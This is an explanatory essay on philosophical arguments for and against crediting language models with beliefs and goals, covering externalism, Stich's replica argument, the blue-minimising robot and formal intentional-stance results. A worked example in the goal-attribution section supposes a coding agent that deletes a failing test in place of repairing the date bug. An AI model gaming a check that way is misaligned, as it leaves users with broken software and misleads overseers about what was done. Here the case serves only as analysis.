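# Eliminativist arguments against attributing beliefs and goals to language models

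## What eliminativists deny, and what beliefs and goals are

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models, and users soon talk about the chatbots much as they talk about each other, saying that one thinks the meeting is on Tuesday or wants to be helpful. Philosophers call the practice behind such remarks folk psychology. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes it as the habit of ascribing attitudes like belief and desire to people and animals to explain and predict what they do, using unspoken generalisations, such as that people tend to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. To believe something, in this sense, is to take it to be true. A goal is an outcome towards which a system's choices tend.

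Eliminativists about language models hold that the models have no beliefs or goals, so every sentence that attributes one to them is literally false, even if it is useful. Some authors prefer the word deflationism. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use it for the denial that any attribution of mentality to language models is accurate or appropriate, and call the opposing view inflationism. They add that few writers are deflationists about everything, and that most argue about one capacity at a time. In the wider dispute, some researchers credit the models with human-like capacities and others see shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace this split to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

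The word "eliminativism" comes from a much larger claim than the one about language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, James Cornman introduced the phrase "eliminative materialism" in 1968, and a 1981 article by Paul Churchland did much to shape the modern debate. Churchland argued that folk psychology is a theory and that it is false. Eliminativists of his kind expect a mature science of the mind to have no place for beliefs, just as the modern account of schizophrenia includes nothing that corresponds to a demon. By contrast, physicists revised almost everything they had thought about light but still concluded that it exists and is a form of electromagnetic radiation.

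Churchland's kind of eliminativism holds that nobody has beliefs, and critics have long objected that the view refutes itself. Eliminativism about language models alone is a narrower claim, which follows from Churchland's but does not depend on it. Someone who defends only the narrower claim has to name something that people have and models lack. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take on a similar task in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention were behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. Their argument denies models these intentions rather than beliefs, but like the narrower claim, it applies to models and not to human speakers.

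### Positions that are easy to confuse with eliminativism

Eliminativists hold that attributions of beliefs and goals to models are false, so someone who doesn't know whether models have beliefs is not an eliminativist, even if they lean strongly towards "no". In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are roughly agnostic. They find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but leave open whether models are disposed to act in the stable way that beliefs and desires require, and call the data inconclusive. They also mention, without pursuing it, the possibility that models differ so much from existing minds that there is no fact of the matter about how our concepts apply to them. This would not support eliminativism either, because the attributions would be indeterminate rather than false.

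Fictionalists treat talk of a machine's beliefs as a useful fiction, and Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies the label to conversational programs. On such a view, a user who says "it thinks you meant the other file" is speaking like a reader who says that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. Fictionalists and eliminativists can agree about what is inside the machine and still interpret the user's sentence differently. Eliminativists read it literally and consider it false, whereas fictionalists deny that the user was offering it as a literal truth and see no reason to stop talking this way.

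This makes people's talk a poor guide to what they think. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) gives the example of John, who says that a NAO robot (a small humanoid machine) believes something. John may be a robotics engineer who is convinced that robots have no minds. He might say it anyway to influence what a bystander thinks, or because he is not speaking literally. Likewise, a researcher can remove the word "belief" from her technical papers without denying that models have beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws a comparison with weeds, which certainly exist even though botanists have no scientific use for the category.

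Others think that models have beliefs unlike ours. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a version of this view, which they call "modest inflationism". They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of belief, on which a belief is an inner state with a content and a suitable causal role, and call any state that fits this account an "F-belief". An F-belief may lack the self-awareness or emotional quality of many human beliefs, but they argue that it is still a genuinely mental state, and that a model with one has a minimal kind of belief. This view contradicts eliminativism, even though saying that models have "thin and strange" beliefs can sound like a concession to it.

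People can avoid this dispute by using the term "quasi-belief". Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models we interact with as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A quasi-belief is a state attributed for its use in prediction, whether or not it is a real belief. As Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, one school of philosophers offers the same definition, word for word, as a theory of belief, but Chalmers offers it only as a stipulation. An eliminativist can therefore accept Congdon's example, that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare, without conceding that Claude has real beliefs.

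### How a language model produces text

Only a little of the machinery matters here. A model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer a mechanism called self-attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, and a further small network transforms the result. From the final list the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If θ stands for the model's internal settings and x₁ to xₜ for the text so far, the output is

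P_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ).

Given the text "The capital of France is", a competent model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". Software around the network then samples a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers.

The settings θ are the weights. Training fixes them, and nothing a user types afterwards changes them. To get from a text to a prediction, the network computes numbers called activations, and it computes new ones for each token. Apart from random sampling, any difference between one conversation and another must therefore come from the text the model is currently processing, which is held in the context window. Notes saved from an earlier session can affect a model only by entering the window as more text.

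Training has two main phases. In the first, developers feed the model the beginnings of an enormous number of existing texts and adjust the weights to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The resulting model predicts text well but converses poorly. In the second phase, called fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and the developers adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. This phase produces the assistant that people use.

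The debate also depends on what is supposed to have the beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, notes that a language model in the strict sense is just the function written above, and does nothing until somebody embeds it in a larger system such as a chatbot app. He thinks it reasonable to speak of knowledge encoded in the bare model, but misleading to speak of the beliefs of a completely passive entity. He also rejects the reading of an earlier paper of his as a reductionist manifesto, which readers had made more than once. His doubt concerns the trained model on its own, which is one of several candidates. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish the model from an instance of it, meaning the same weights together with a particular text in the context window. Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities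 tied to the memory thread of a conversation. Another candidate is the character that the system presents. An eliminativist has to deny beliefs to all of these, and an argument that bare weights have no goals doesn't address the running conversation.

### Three accounts of belief and goal

Whether a model has beliefs also depends on what a belief is. Two examples will help distinguish the competing answers. In the first, a chatbot might believe that Paris is the capital of France. In the second, a coding agent (a language model connected to tools for editing and running programs) might have the goal of fixing a bug that makes a booking program reject 29 February as a date.

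Representationalists hold that to believe or want something is to have an inner state that carries that content and helps to cause behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say in *AI Wellbeing*, quoting an earlier estimate, that probably most philosophers of mind accept some form of this view about belief. For a chatbot to believe that Paris is the capital of France, its weights or activations must represent that fact in a way that affects its output, such as its answer to a quiz question or its advice about which embassy is in which city. Representing the content is not enough, because a model that processes the sentence "Lyon is the capital of France" presumably represents Lyon as the capital too, without taking it to be so. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore consider a further requirement, that the network somehow mark certain contents as true and use the mark to settle what to output.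 They report that researchers disagree about whether existing studies have found such a mark.

For a representationalist, the goal of fixing the bug is another kind of inner state. Its content is that the program accepts 29 February, and its role is to drive the agent's edits until the program does. Unlike with humans, it is unclear whether the instruction "fix the date bug", which is in the context window in plain English, is itself the agent's goal or only something the agent has read. A representationalist will want to know what the network does with the instruction. If altering the activations that encode it would redirect the edits, there is a good case that the network contains the goal.

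Dispositionalists look at the pattern of conduct and ignore the wiring. To believe or want something, on their view, is to be disposed to act, speak and reason in certain ways across many circumstances, most of which may never arise. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, spells out what this would take for our first example. The model would have to:

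- output that Paris is the capital, or something to that effect, consistently when asked;
- do so frequently when the fact bears on some other answer;
- rarely output the negation, or anything that would read as a confession of ignorance;
- commonly draw the obvious consequences when they matter to the text it is producing;
- keep all these dispositions fairly stable unless it meets new evidence to the contrary.

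Schwitzgebel leaves the conditions vague on purpose, just as the conditions for being an extravert are vague. Each holds only other things being equal, so interference can keep a disposition from showing without removing it. He judged that chatbots of early 2025 did not in general meet these conditions, though they already showed excellent stability on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

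He calls the result "belief\*" rather than belief, because on his account full belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised on being told that the capital is Lyon. A system that had the behaviour but no experience would be at best an in-between case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call accounts like his wide dispositionalism, and those that leave consciousness out narrow dispositionalism. Robert Stalnaker's narrow version defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true.

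On Stalnaker's definition, the coding agent has the goal of fixing the bug if it is disposed to do whatever would get the code to accept 29 February if its beliefs about the code were true. That includes opening another file if the fault lies there, and trying again when the first repair fails. This goal is hard to distinguish from similar ones. An agent whose goal was only to make a failing test pass would usually make the same edits, but the two agents would behave differently where they could simply delete the test.

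Smolin and Wilder quote an interpretationist definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher most associated with this view, concluded that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". One objection is that thermometers might also qualify. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett replies that attributing beliefs and desires to a system counts only when it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

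In the Paris case, the interpretationist asks how well one can predict the chatbot's answers about embassies and train journeys by supposing that it believes Paris is the capital and aims to answer correctly. Both suppositions are necessary, because one can't predict behavior from a belief without also supposing a desire. A chatbot that is helping a user write a comic sketch may well call Lyon the capital, and a good interpreter will explain this by its aim of helping with the sketch.

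Coding agents give the interpretationist more behavior to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that break an objective into parts, write and debug code across several files, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. An interpreter would naturally predict this behavior by attributing to the agent the goal of meeting the user's specification. They also list some complications: the user sets the goal, each session starts from a blank slate, and the agent's conduct reflects its training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests without any clear ranking among them. The first looks weak, because an employee who repairs a program on her manager's instructions still has the goal of repairing it. The second is a stronger objection to attributing lasting convictions than to attributing a goal that only has to last one session. The lack of a ranking is more serious, because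 an interpreter who cannot tell which of several competing aims the agent will follow cannot predict much.

What an eliminativist can concede depends on which of these accounts is right. Many people are inclined to think that attributing beliefs to models is useful for prediction but false. A representationalist can consistently say this, on the grounds that the predictions succeed but no inner state of the right sort produces them. A wide dispositionalist can say something similar, on the grounds that models lack the experiences that go with belief. For an interpretationist, the view is nearly a contradiction, because predicting well enough, and better than its rivals, is what makes an attribution true. An eliminativist who concedes that belief attributions are that useful therefore has to reject interpretationism.

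### The argument from difficulty of detection

These accounts let us state the argument that most needs examination. It is a reconstruction that combines considerations usually presented separately, and no single author is responsible for its wording.

1. Beliefs and goals are relational: whether a system has them depends on how it stands to other things, such as its surroundings, its task or an interpreter.
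2. Behaviour shows them only intermittently.
3. So beliefs and goals are hard to detect.
4. We should not say that something exists if we cannot reliably detect it.
5. So language models have no beliefs or goals.

The conclusion depends on step 4. The first three steps describe what beliefs and goals are like and how they come to light, and all three could be true of a system that had many of both. In the booking program, for example, the bug is relational, because rejecting 29 February is a fault only in relation to what the program is for. If customers book for the same day, the bug appears on one day in 1,461, so a tester who works in March will probably miss it. Programmers conclude that such bugs are hard to find, and they keep looking.

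Step 4 also fails to connect step 3 to step 5, for two reasons. First, step 3 is that beliefs are *hard* to detect, while step 4 is about what we *cannot reliably* detect, and a difficult search may still succeed with better methods or more trials. Second, step 4 is a rule about what to say. Anyone who follows it will refrain from asserting that models have beliefs, as an agnostic already does. To conclude that models have no beliefs, the eliminativist has to replace the rule with a stronger principle, that what we cannot reliably detect does not exist. The argument would then be valid if the first gap were also closed, but the principle is very hard to accept, because it implies that the booking program had no bug until somebody had a reliable way to find it.

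The closest published argument reaches a much weaker conclusion. Grzankowski and colleagues formulate what they call the Robustness Strategy, which starts from a model's failures on varied versions of a task it had seemed to master. If the model had the capacity in question, it should succeed on all of these versions. Because it fails on some, the capacity no longer best explains its successes, and we should lower our confidence that the model has it. This inference compares explanations and doesn't rely on a general principle that rules out things that are difficult to detect. Grzankowski and colleagues go on to criticise even this strategy.

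Interpretationism gives the best support for something like step 4. If having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it, then a system cannot have a belief that no interpreter could ever discover. But the interpreter in this claim is an ideal one. Donald Davidson, another founder of the view, wrote of what a "fully informed interpreter" could learn, and such an interpreter has seen, or can work out, what the system would do in every relevant circumstance. A research team with a few hundred prompts knows much less, so its failure to find a belief would show that there was none only if its search had come close to exhausting what there was to find.

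## The argument that beliefs and goals are relations, not properties of the system

The argument from difficulty of detection begins with the claim that beliefs and goals are relational, meaning that they depend on a model's relation to things outside it. This claim alone does not show that models have no beliefs, because a thing can have relational properties. For example, a key really does have the property of opening the front door of number 12, even though a locksmith could take that property away by changing the lock without touching the key.

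The eliminativist still has to say what is wrong with these particular relational properties. The most developed answer is that they explain nothing about what a system does. This argument was originally about human psychology, but it applies to language models with little change.

### How the world helps to settle what a belief is about

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. A woman on Earth who knows no chemistry and her exact double on Twin Earth both say "water is wet". Putnam concluded that the first woman's word refers to H₂O and her double's to XYZ, although nothing inside the two women accounts for the difference.

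Other philosophers drew the same conclusion about beliefs, and Tyler Burge argued that how other people use words matters too. In his example, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false, because doctors use the word only for a disease of the joints. If the same man, with the same body and private experiences, had grown up among doctors who also used "arthritis" for thigh complaints, he would have expressed a different belief in the same words, and it could have been true. Putnam and Burge popularized this view, called externalism about content, which holds that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings and history.

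Human doubles are imaginary, but developers run exact copies of language models every day. Suppose that two companies use the same chatbot, and someone at each company types "Anna has moved the budget meeting to Tuesday". The weights and the text are the same, so the activations are too. But there are two Annas and two meetings, and only one of the meetings is on Tuesday. If the two copies have beliefs about the meetings, one belief is true and the other is false.

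A researcher who studied only the activations could not tell which Anna either belief was about, but anybody who knew where the copy was running could tell at once. A relational property is hard to detect only for someone who looks at just one end of the relation. This matters for the argument from difficulty of detection, which uses the claim that beliefs and goals are relational to suggest that they are hard to detect.

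### The replica argument

In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich uses cases like these in an argument about science. He starts from what he calls the principle of psychological autonomy, which says that a psychology that explains behaviour may use only the properties a person would share with an atom-for-atom replica. This excludes the person's history and relations to outside things.

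The principle looks reasonable when applied to knowledge. Suppose Jones believes that there is no greatest prime number, and so writes this in an exam. He may know it, or the person who told him may have only been guessing. His answer would be the same either way, so a psychologist explaining it needs to consider his belief but can ignore whether it amounts to knowledge.

Stich then applies the same treatment to belief itself. He believes that he has tasted a bottle of Château d'Yquem 1962. Somebody now creates a replica of him and asks both of them whether they have ever tasted it, and both say yes. Stich's belief is true. The replica's is false, since the replica has only just come into existence and has never drunk any wine. The argument runs:

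1. A science that explains behaviour needs only properties that a person shares with a physical replica.
2. If one belief is true and another is false, they are different beliefs.
3. A person can have a true belief where the replica has a false one.
4. So a person and a replica can have different beliefs while sharing everything that the science needs.
5. So the science does not need beliefs of that sort.

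The argument is valid, and the example of the two chatbot copies is a version of it that requires no science fiction. But its conclusion is narrower than it may seem. The wine example doesn't apply to the belief that there is no greatest prime, which is true for both the person and the replica. Stich claims only that many belief properties, perhaps most of those used in everyday explanations, cannot play a role in the science.

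More importantly for eliminativism, the conclusion is about what a science needs. Looking back on the argument in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich (2011) notes that his official thesis "certainly does not entail" that beliefs and desires do not exist. Eliminativism follows only with the added premise that nothing exists unless the science of the mind has a use for it, and the example of weeds already counts against that premise.

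Stich reports that Burge, Kitcher, Owens and Baker all rejected the first premise, arguing that explanatory psychology does not in fact limit itself to what replicas share. Others attacked the second premise, some by arguing that common sense does not consistently distinguish beliefs by their truth conditions. In everyday talk, Stich and his replica do seem, in one sense, to believe the same thing, which each would express as "I have tasted it".

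Jerry Fodor accepted both premises and still kept a kind of belief. He proposed that psychologists use a second notion, narrow content. Narrow content does not settle what a belief is about in the outside world, so replicas share it. On this proposal, the two copies of the chatbot are in states with the same narrow content, something like "the person called Anna in this conversation has moved the meeting", but each state is about a different Anna because of where the copy is running. Stich objects that narrow content would be of little use, because a psychology built on it could not state many of the generalisations psychologists want. Since this objection is about usefulness, somebody who accepts the whole replica argument can still credit a language model with narrow beliefs, and an eliminativist would need a separate argument against those.

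### What relational properties explain

Ordinary explanations cast doubt on the first premise, which is the one the eliminativist most needs, because relational properties such as being money, being camouflaged and being a predator explain things. A twenty-pound note buys lunch in London because it is money there, but the same note may buy nothing in a village on another continent. A pale moth survives on pale bark because it is camouflaged, but on a trunk black with soot the same wings get it eaten. An ecologist who knew everything about the bodies of foxes, but not that they prey on rabbits, could not explain why rabbits multiply when the foxes die out.

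Stich has a fair answer to the first of these. A perfect replica of the banknote would also buy lunch, so whether the note is genuine makes no difference to the purchase. His principle ignores exactly those relational differences that don't affect the behaviour in question.

However, whether a relation has an effect depends on how one describes the behaviour. Two copies of the coding agent from the date-bug example could have identical text in their context windows and make the same edit, while one is connected to the live booking program and the other to an abandoned duplicate. The connection is irrelevant to explaining why each copy produced those tokens, but essential to explaining why customers can now book for 29 February. Engineers and users mostly want the second kind of explanation, so they describe agents as having fixed the bug or failed to fix it.

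*It Is What You Think*, an essay that treats thinking as an activity embedded in its surroundings, criticizes even philosophers who are sympathetic to belief, including Dennett, for conceding that the causal powers of a mental state depend only on what is inside the thinker. One can resist the replica argument without rejecting this claim, because some of the things worth explaining are also relational.

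### The blue-minimising robot

Goals are relational in another way, because a goal links a policy to an environment. A policy is a rule for what a system does, given what it has observed so far. The same policy can reliably bring about an outcome in one environment and never in another.

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the standard illustration. The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret, and it runs a very short program. It moves forward a set distance and sweeps the scene with the camera. It averages the colour values of the pixels, and if the blue component passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at the part of the world that looked blue, and then moves on.

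People who watch this robot will conclude that its goal is to destroy blue objects. Perhaps a hospital uses it to kill cancer cells that surgeons have marked with blue dye. Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. To reduce the blue, the robot should shoot the projector, but it fires at the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room. Next he covers the robot's camera with a lens that turns yellow into blue. The robot does nothing to prevent or correct for this, and afterwards it shoots yellow things.

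Alexander also imagines that the robot has a side module with human-level intelligence. The module has no access to the program and learns about the robot only by watching what it does. It may come to believe that it is on a quest against blue. Teaching the module how holograms work does not change how the robot behaves, because what the module learns has no influence on the laser.

He concludes that the robot "is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". One could instead say that the robot minimises whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except in the case of holograms, but he regards this as overfitting the description to the robot's behaviour. The people who built the robot had the goal of minimising blue, but their code did not capture it.

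He is right about the robot. The goal that observers assigned predicts that it will shoot the projector, and it doesn't. An interpretationist would withdraw the attribution for the same reason. This failed prediction doesn't show that a machine which merely runs its program cannot have goals, though some readers draw that lesson. A second robot might turn its laser on the projector, and stop to pull the lens off before carrying on. It would also be running a program, so if that doesn't disqualify it from having goals, it can't be what disqualifies the first robot.

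The two robots differ in how their behaviour changes when their surroundings change, and a coding agent can be tested for the same difference. When told that the faulty date check is in a different file, an agent like the first robot would keep editing the old file, while an agent with the goal of fixing the bug would open the new one.

### A formal version

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express this dependence on surroundings mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. The intentional stance is Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. McGregor et al. ask when that treatment is consistent with what a system does, and leave open whether true agency requires anything more.

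Their system receives sensor values and produces actions, one per time step, and its policy π fixes the probability of each action after any history. They pair the policy with what they call a teleo-environment, ε. This receives the actions and returns sensor values, and at each step it also produces a marker for success or lack of success, which the system cannot see. Write V(π, ε) for the probability that success occurs at least once when π runs in ε. An observer may attribute ε to the system if no other policy would do better there:

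V(π, ε) ≥ V(π′, ε) for every policy π′.

So ε describes a goal and a set of beliefs together. The success marker gives the goal, and the way ε responds to actions gives the system's beliefs about its surroundings. These beliefs can be false, because ε need not resemble the system's real surroundings. An observer could therefore attribute a goal to the blue-minimising robot again, just by adding that it believes, incorrigibly, that whatever looks blue is a solid object the laser can destroy.

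One example shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Only a system's first success counts. On its first move, the system either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell X from Y. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y, so the best policy is always to do B.

One permissible interpretation of the system doing B is that it believes it is in Y. This follows from what McGregor and colleagues call value-laden filtering, a rule that updates the attributed beliefs on both the latest observation and the assumption that success has not yet occurred. Another permissible interpretation is that the system believes X is nine times as likely as Y, as the evidence suggests, but sees nothing left to gain in X. Both interpretations fit every action the system takes.

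Very little is required for an attribution to be permissible. McGregor and colleagues prove that for every deterministic policy there is some teleo-environment in which it is uniquely best. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. They also prove that a policy with any randomness in it is never uniquely best, because it mixes deterministic policies that would do equally well. But an operator can make a chatbot deterministic by always taking the most probable token, and nobody thinks that this setting gives the chatbot goals, so unique optimality cannot be what makes a goal real.

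McGregor and colleagues accept that their theorem challenges methods that identify agents by looking for optimal behaviour. But these results don't help the eliminativist. If attributions only had to be consistent with behaviour, everything would have beliefs and goals, including thermostats. To exclude language models, the eliminativist needs a standard by which some attributions are better than others, and must then show that every attribution to a language model fails to meet it. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks such a standard, and suspect that it will come from the study of agents with limited memory and computing power.

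### One policy, two goals

A small calculation shows how observers choose between goals. In the booking program, only the test that tries to book for 29 February fails. Suppose the coding agent can do one of three things: repair the date check, delete the failing test or do nothing. A repair works with probability 0.8, and if it works the test passes. The agent might have the date goal, which is that the program accepts 29 February, or the test goal, which is that no test fails. The table gives the probability that each action achieves each goal, first when the test file is locked, so that trying to delete the test has no effect, and then when it is unlocked.

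| Action | Date goal, file locked | Test goal, file locked | Date goal, file unlocked | Test goal, file unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the check | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Delete the test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While the file is locked, repairing the check is the best policy for both goals, so an observer can't tell which goal the agent has, however many sessions they watch. Once the file is unlocked, an agent with the date goal still repairs the check, because deleting the test would gain it nothing, but an agent with the test goal deletes the test, because that is certain to succeed.

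There is a complication if the agent repairs the check in the unlocked condition, because it may not know that the file is unlocked. Let q be the probability that it assigns to the deletion working. For an agent with the test goal, deletion then offers a probability of success of q, against 0.8 for a repair, so it will delete the test only if q is above 0.8. An agent that wants nothing except passing tests, and thinks the file as likely locked as not, will repair the check like a conscientious programmer. To rule out the test goal, the observer also has to make sure that the agent knows about the file, for instance by having it list the file's permissions first. (All of this assumes an agent that chooses the best action. Real agents make mistakes, and observers would want many trials.)

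Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a goal from behaviour. Machine learning researchers usually make it manageable by taking the environment as given. McGregor and colleagues let the goal and environment vary together, which is why so many attributions fit the same behaviour. An observer could still defend the test goal by saying that the agent read the permissions and didn't believe them. The behaviour doesn't rule this out, but the added disbelief makes the explanation longer without predicting anything new, and people routinely reject such explanations of each other's behaviour.

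### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, draw a more sceptical conclusion from difficulties like these. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing behaviour or by examining a network's insides.

Their main behavioural target is a measure by MacDermott and colleagues. On this measure, a system is directed at an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing that it is optimising for that outcome. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. If the cheese is removed, every route is equally good and the measure is zero for all behaviour, so a mouse that is searching hard for cheese gets the same score as one with no interest in it. This is a real defect in a test that uses only the empty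 maze. The locked test file has the same defect, and both can be fixed by changing the surroundings so that the two hypotheses predict different behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard's second objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Any description of a goal can be made more specific by adding a condition, and they see no general way to tell which of the two goals a system has. Experiments can answer some of these questions, since one can swap the cheese and see whether the mouse still runs. Others may have no answer, but that doesn't mean the mouse has no goal. Someone who goes out to buy a coffee can want the coffee without having a view about the colour of the cup.

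A further difficulty is computational. If two mice are in the maze and each can see what the other does, each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy. Methods for solving such games exist, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard reject the conclusion that a phenomenon this hard to measure must be absent. They write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence" and suggest that the modelling framework may be at fault instead.

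The argument about the insides of networks begins by extending externalism from beliefs to goals. A mouse might learn to find cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow. An astronaut traveling to the Evening Star is traveling to Venus, whether or not she knows it. If a goal depends partly on the environment, even a complete map of the system's internals may leave the goal out.

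Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained probes (classifiers that read information out of a network) to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance. From this they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that the kind of probe they used may explain the result.

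The experiment supports less than that. If the two tasks call for different sorting rules, anyone can tell the networks apart by checking which examples from each task they sort correctly. What a network does with an example depends entirely on its weights, so the weights must differ in a way that the probes failed to detect. It is also a stretch to call sorting points into two groups a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness reveals only a relation between the system and the framework used to model it. If they are right, goals could be relative in the way that speed is. A passenger who walks towards the front of a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and neither is her absolute speed, but it would be a mistake to infer that she is standing still. Similarly, once somebody specifies the test goal and an unlocked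 file, deletion succeeds with probability 1 and repair with probability 0.8, and no observer can choose those numbers. A claim about an agent's goal is incomplete if it leaves out the environment and the level of detail, and it becomes true or false once somebody specifies them.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not seem to want the stronger conclusion either. They propose that goals need not be intrinsic to an agent, but they also recommend simulations with many interacting agents to find out how goal-directed behaviour arises, which suggests they think it exists.

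An eliminativist could reply that beliefs and goals are relative to the person attributing them as well as to the environment. Stich's account of how people ascribe beliefs partly supports this. In *Reply to Egan* he recalls having argued that such ascriptions are vague, sensitive to context, and dependent on how similar the ascriber's outlook is to that of the creature in question. He takes this as a reason to keep them out of serious science, while granting that their everyday uses are important. But a sentence can depend on the speaker and still be true. For example, it can be true that a shop is nearby, even though that depends on who is asking and whether they have a car. Observer-relativity would lead to eliminativism only if all attributions to a language model were equally good. In the booking example they are not, because we would expect an agent with one goal to delete the test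 and an agent with the other to leave it.

### New names and the relation to the world

A more careful eliminativist can accept that relational properties are real and say that models lack the relations that belief requires. No chatbot has seen Paris, for example, so one might doubt that anything in it is about Paris. An externalist can reply that living people refer to Shakespeare without having met him, because they learned his name through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. A model that learned the name from human text might be a link in the same chain.

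Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how much of this a system could do without a mind. They first defend a view they call bibliotechnism, which develops the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology like the library or the printing press. If a page about Shakespeare falls out of a book and into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, but only derivatively, thanks to the page's author. Nobody supposes that the photocopier has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a new sentence can get its meaning in this way. A simple program that replaces the name in a sentence about Shakespeare might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because both the words and the structure come from human text. On this account, a model's output can mean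 something without the model intending anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that this is possible.

They then describe two cases that the account has trouble explaining. In the first, they asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described a "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier uses in the training data. In the second, the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe the picture. The parts it names did not exist before the model drew them.

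Human intentions might still supply the reference, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places where they could enter:

- The people who rate answers during fine-tuning might supply it, but Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without this training can do the task well enough.
- The makers might, as the maker of a thermometer gives meaning to a reading that nobody has thought of. Then the same model would produce meaningful names if one team had built it as a chatbot, and meaningless ones if another team had built it to calculate the probability of sentences, which seems odd.
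- The user who writes the prompt might, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a random process had happened to generate the prompt.
- The reader might. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, though it has difficulty explaining why the same letters mean nothing when the wind draws them in sand.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about her. Interpretationists treat an attribution that explains behavior this well as direct evidence of an intention. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

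It is hard to say how much more confident we should be, because the Starlight case rests on a single output and Lederman and Mahowald assume success on the drawing task without having measured it. A bibliotechnist also has an easy reply to the Starlight case. The phrases around the name already single out Robespierre in borrowed words, so the name could get its reference from them, much as "Jack the Ripper" refers to whoever committed the murders.

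The drawing is harder to explain away because no earlier text is about it. The model's contact with it is also as direct as contact could be, since the model produced the picture and has it in the context window. An eliminativist who objects that models are cut off from the world would need a different objection here. The case is also easy to test. If the model draws a castle and calls the left tower "Orrin", a tester can ask it many exchanges later to make Orrin taller, or to say what stands to the right of Orrin. If it changes the left tower and describes the castle correctly from there, the model is using the name to refer to that tower. If it picks a different tower each time, there is little reason to think "Orrin" ever referred to anything.

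## The argument from behaviour that shows beliefs and goals only intermittently

Chatbots contradict themselves, sometimes within a single reply. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese as number 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes favoured waffles, sometimes favoured eggs, and sometimes did not choose until he pressed it.

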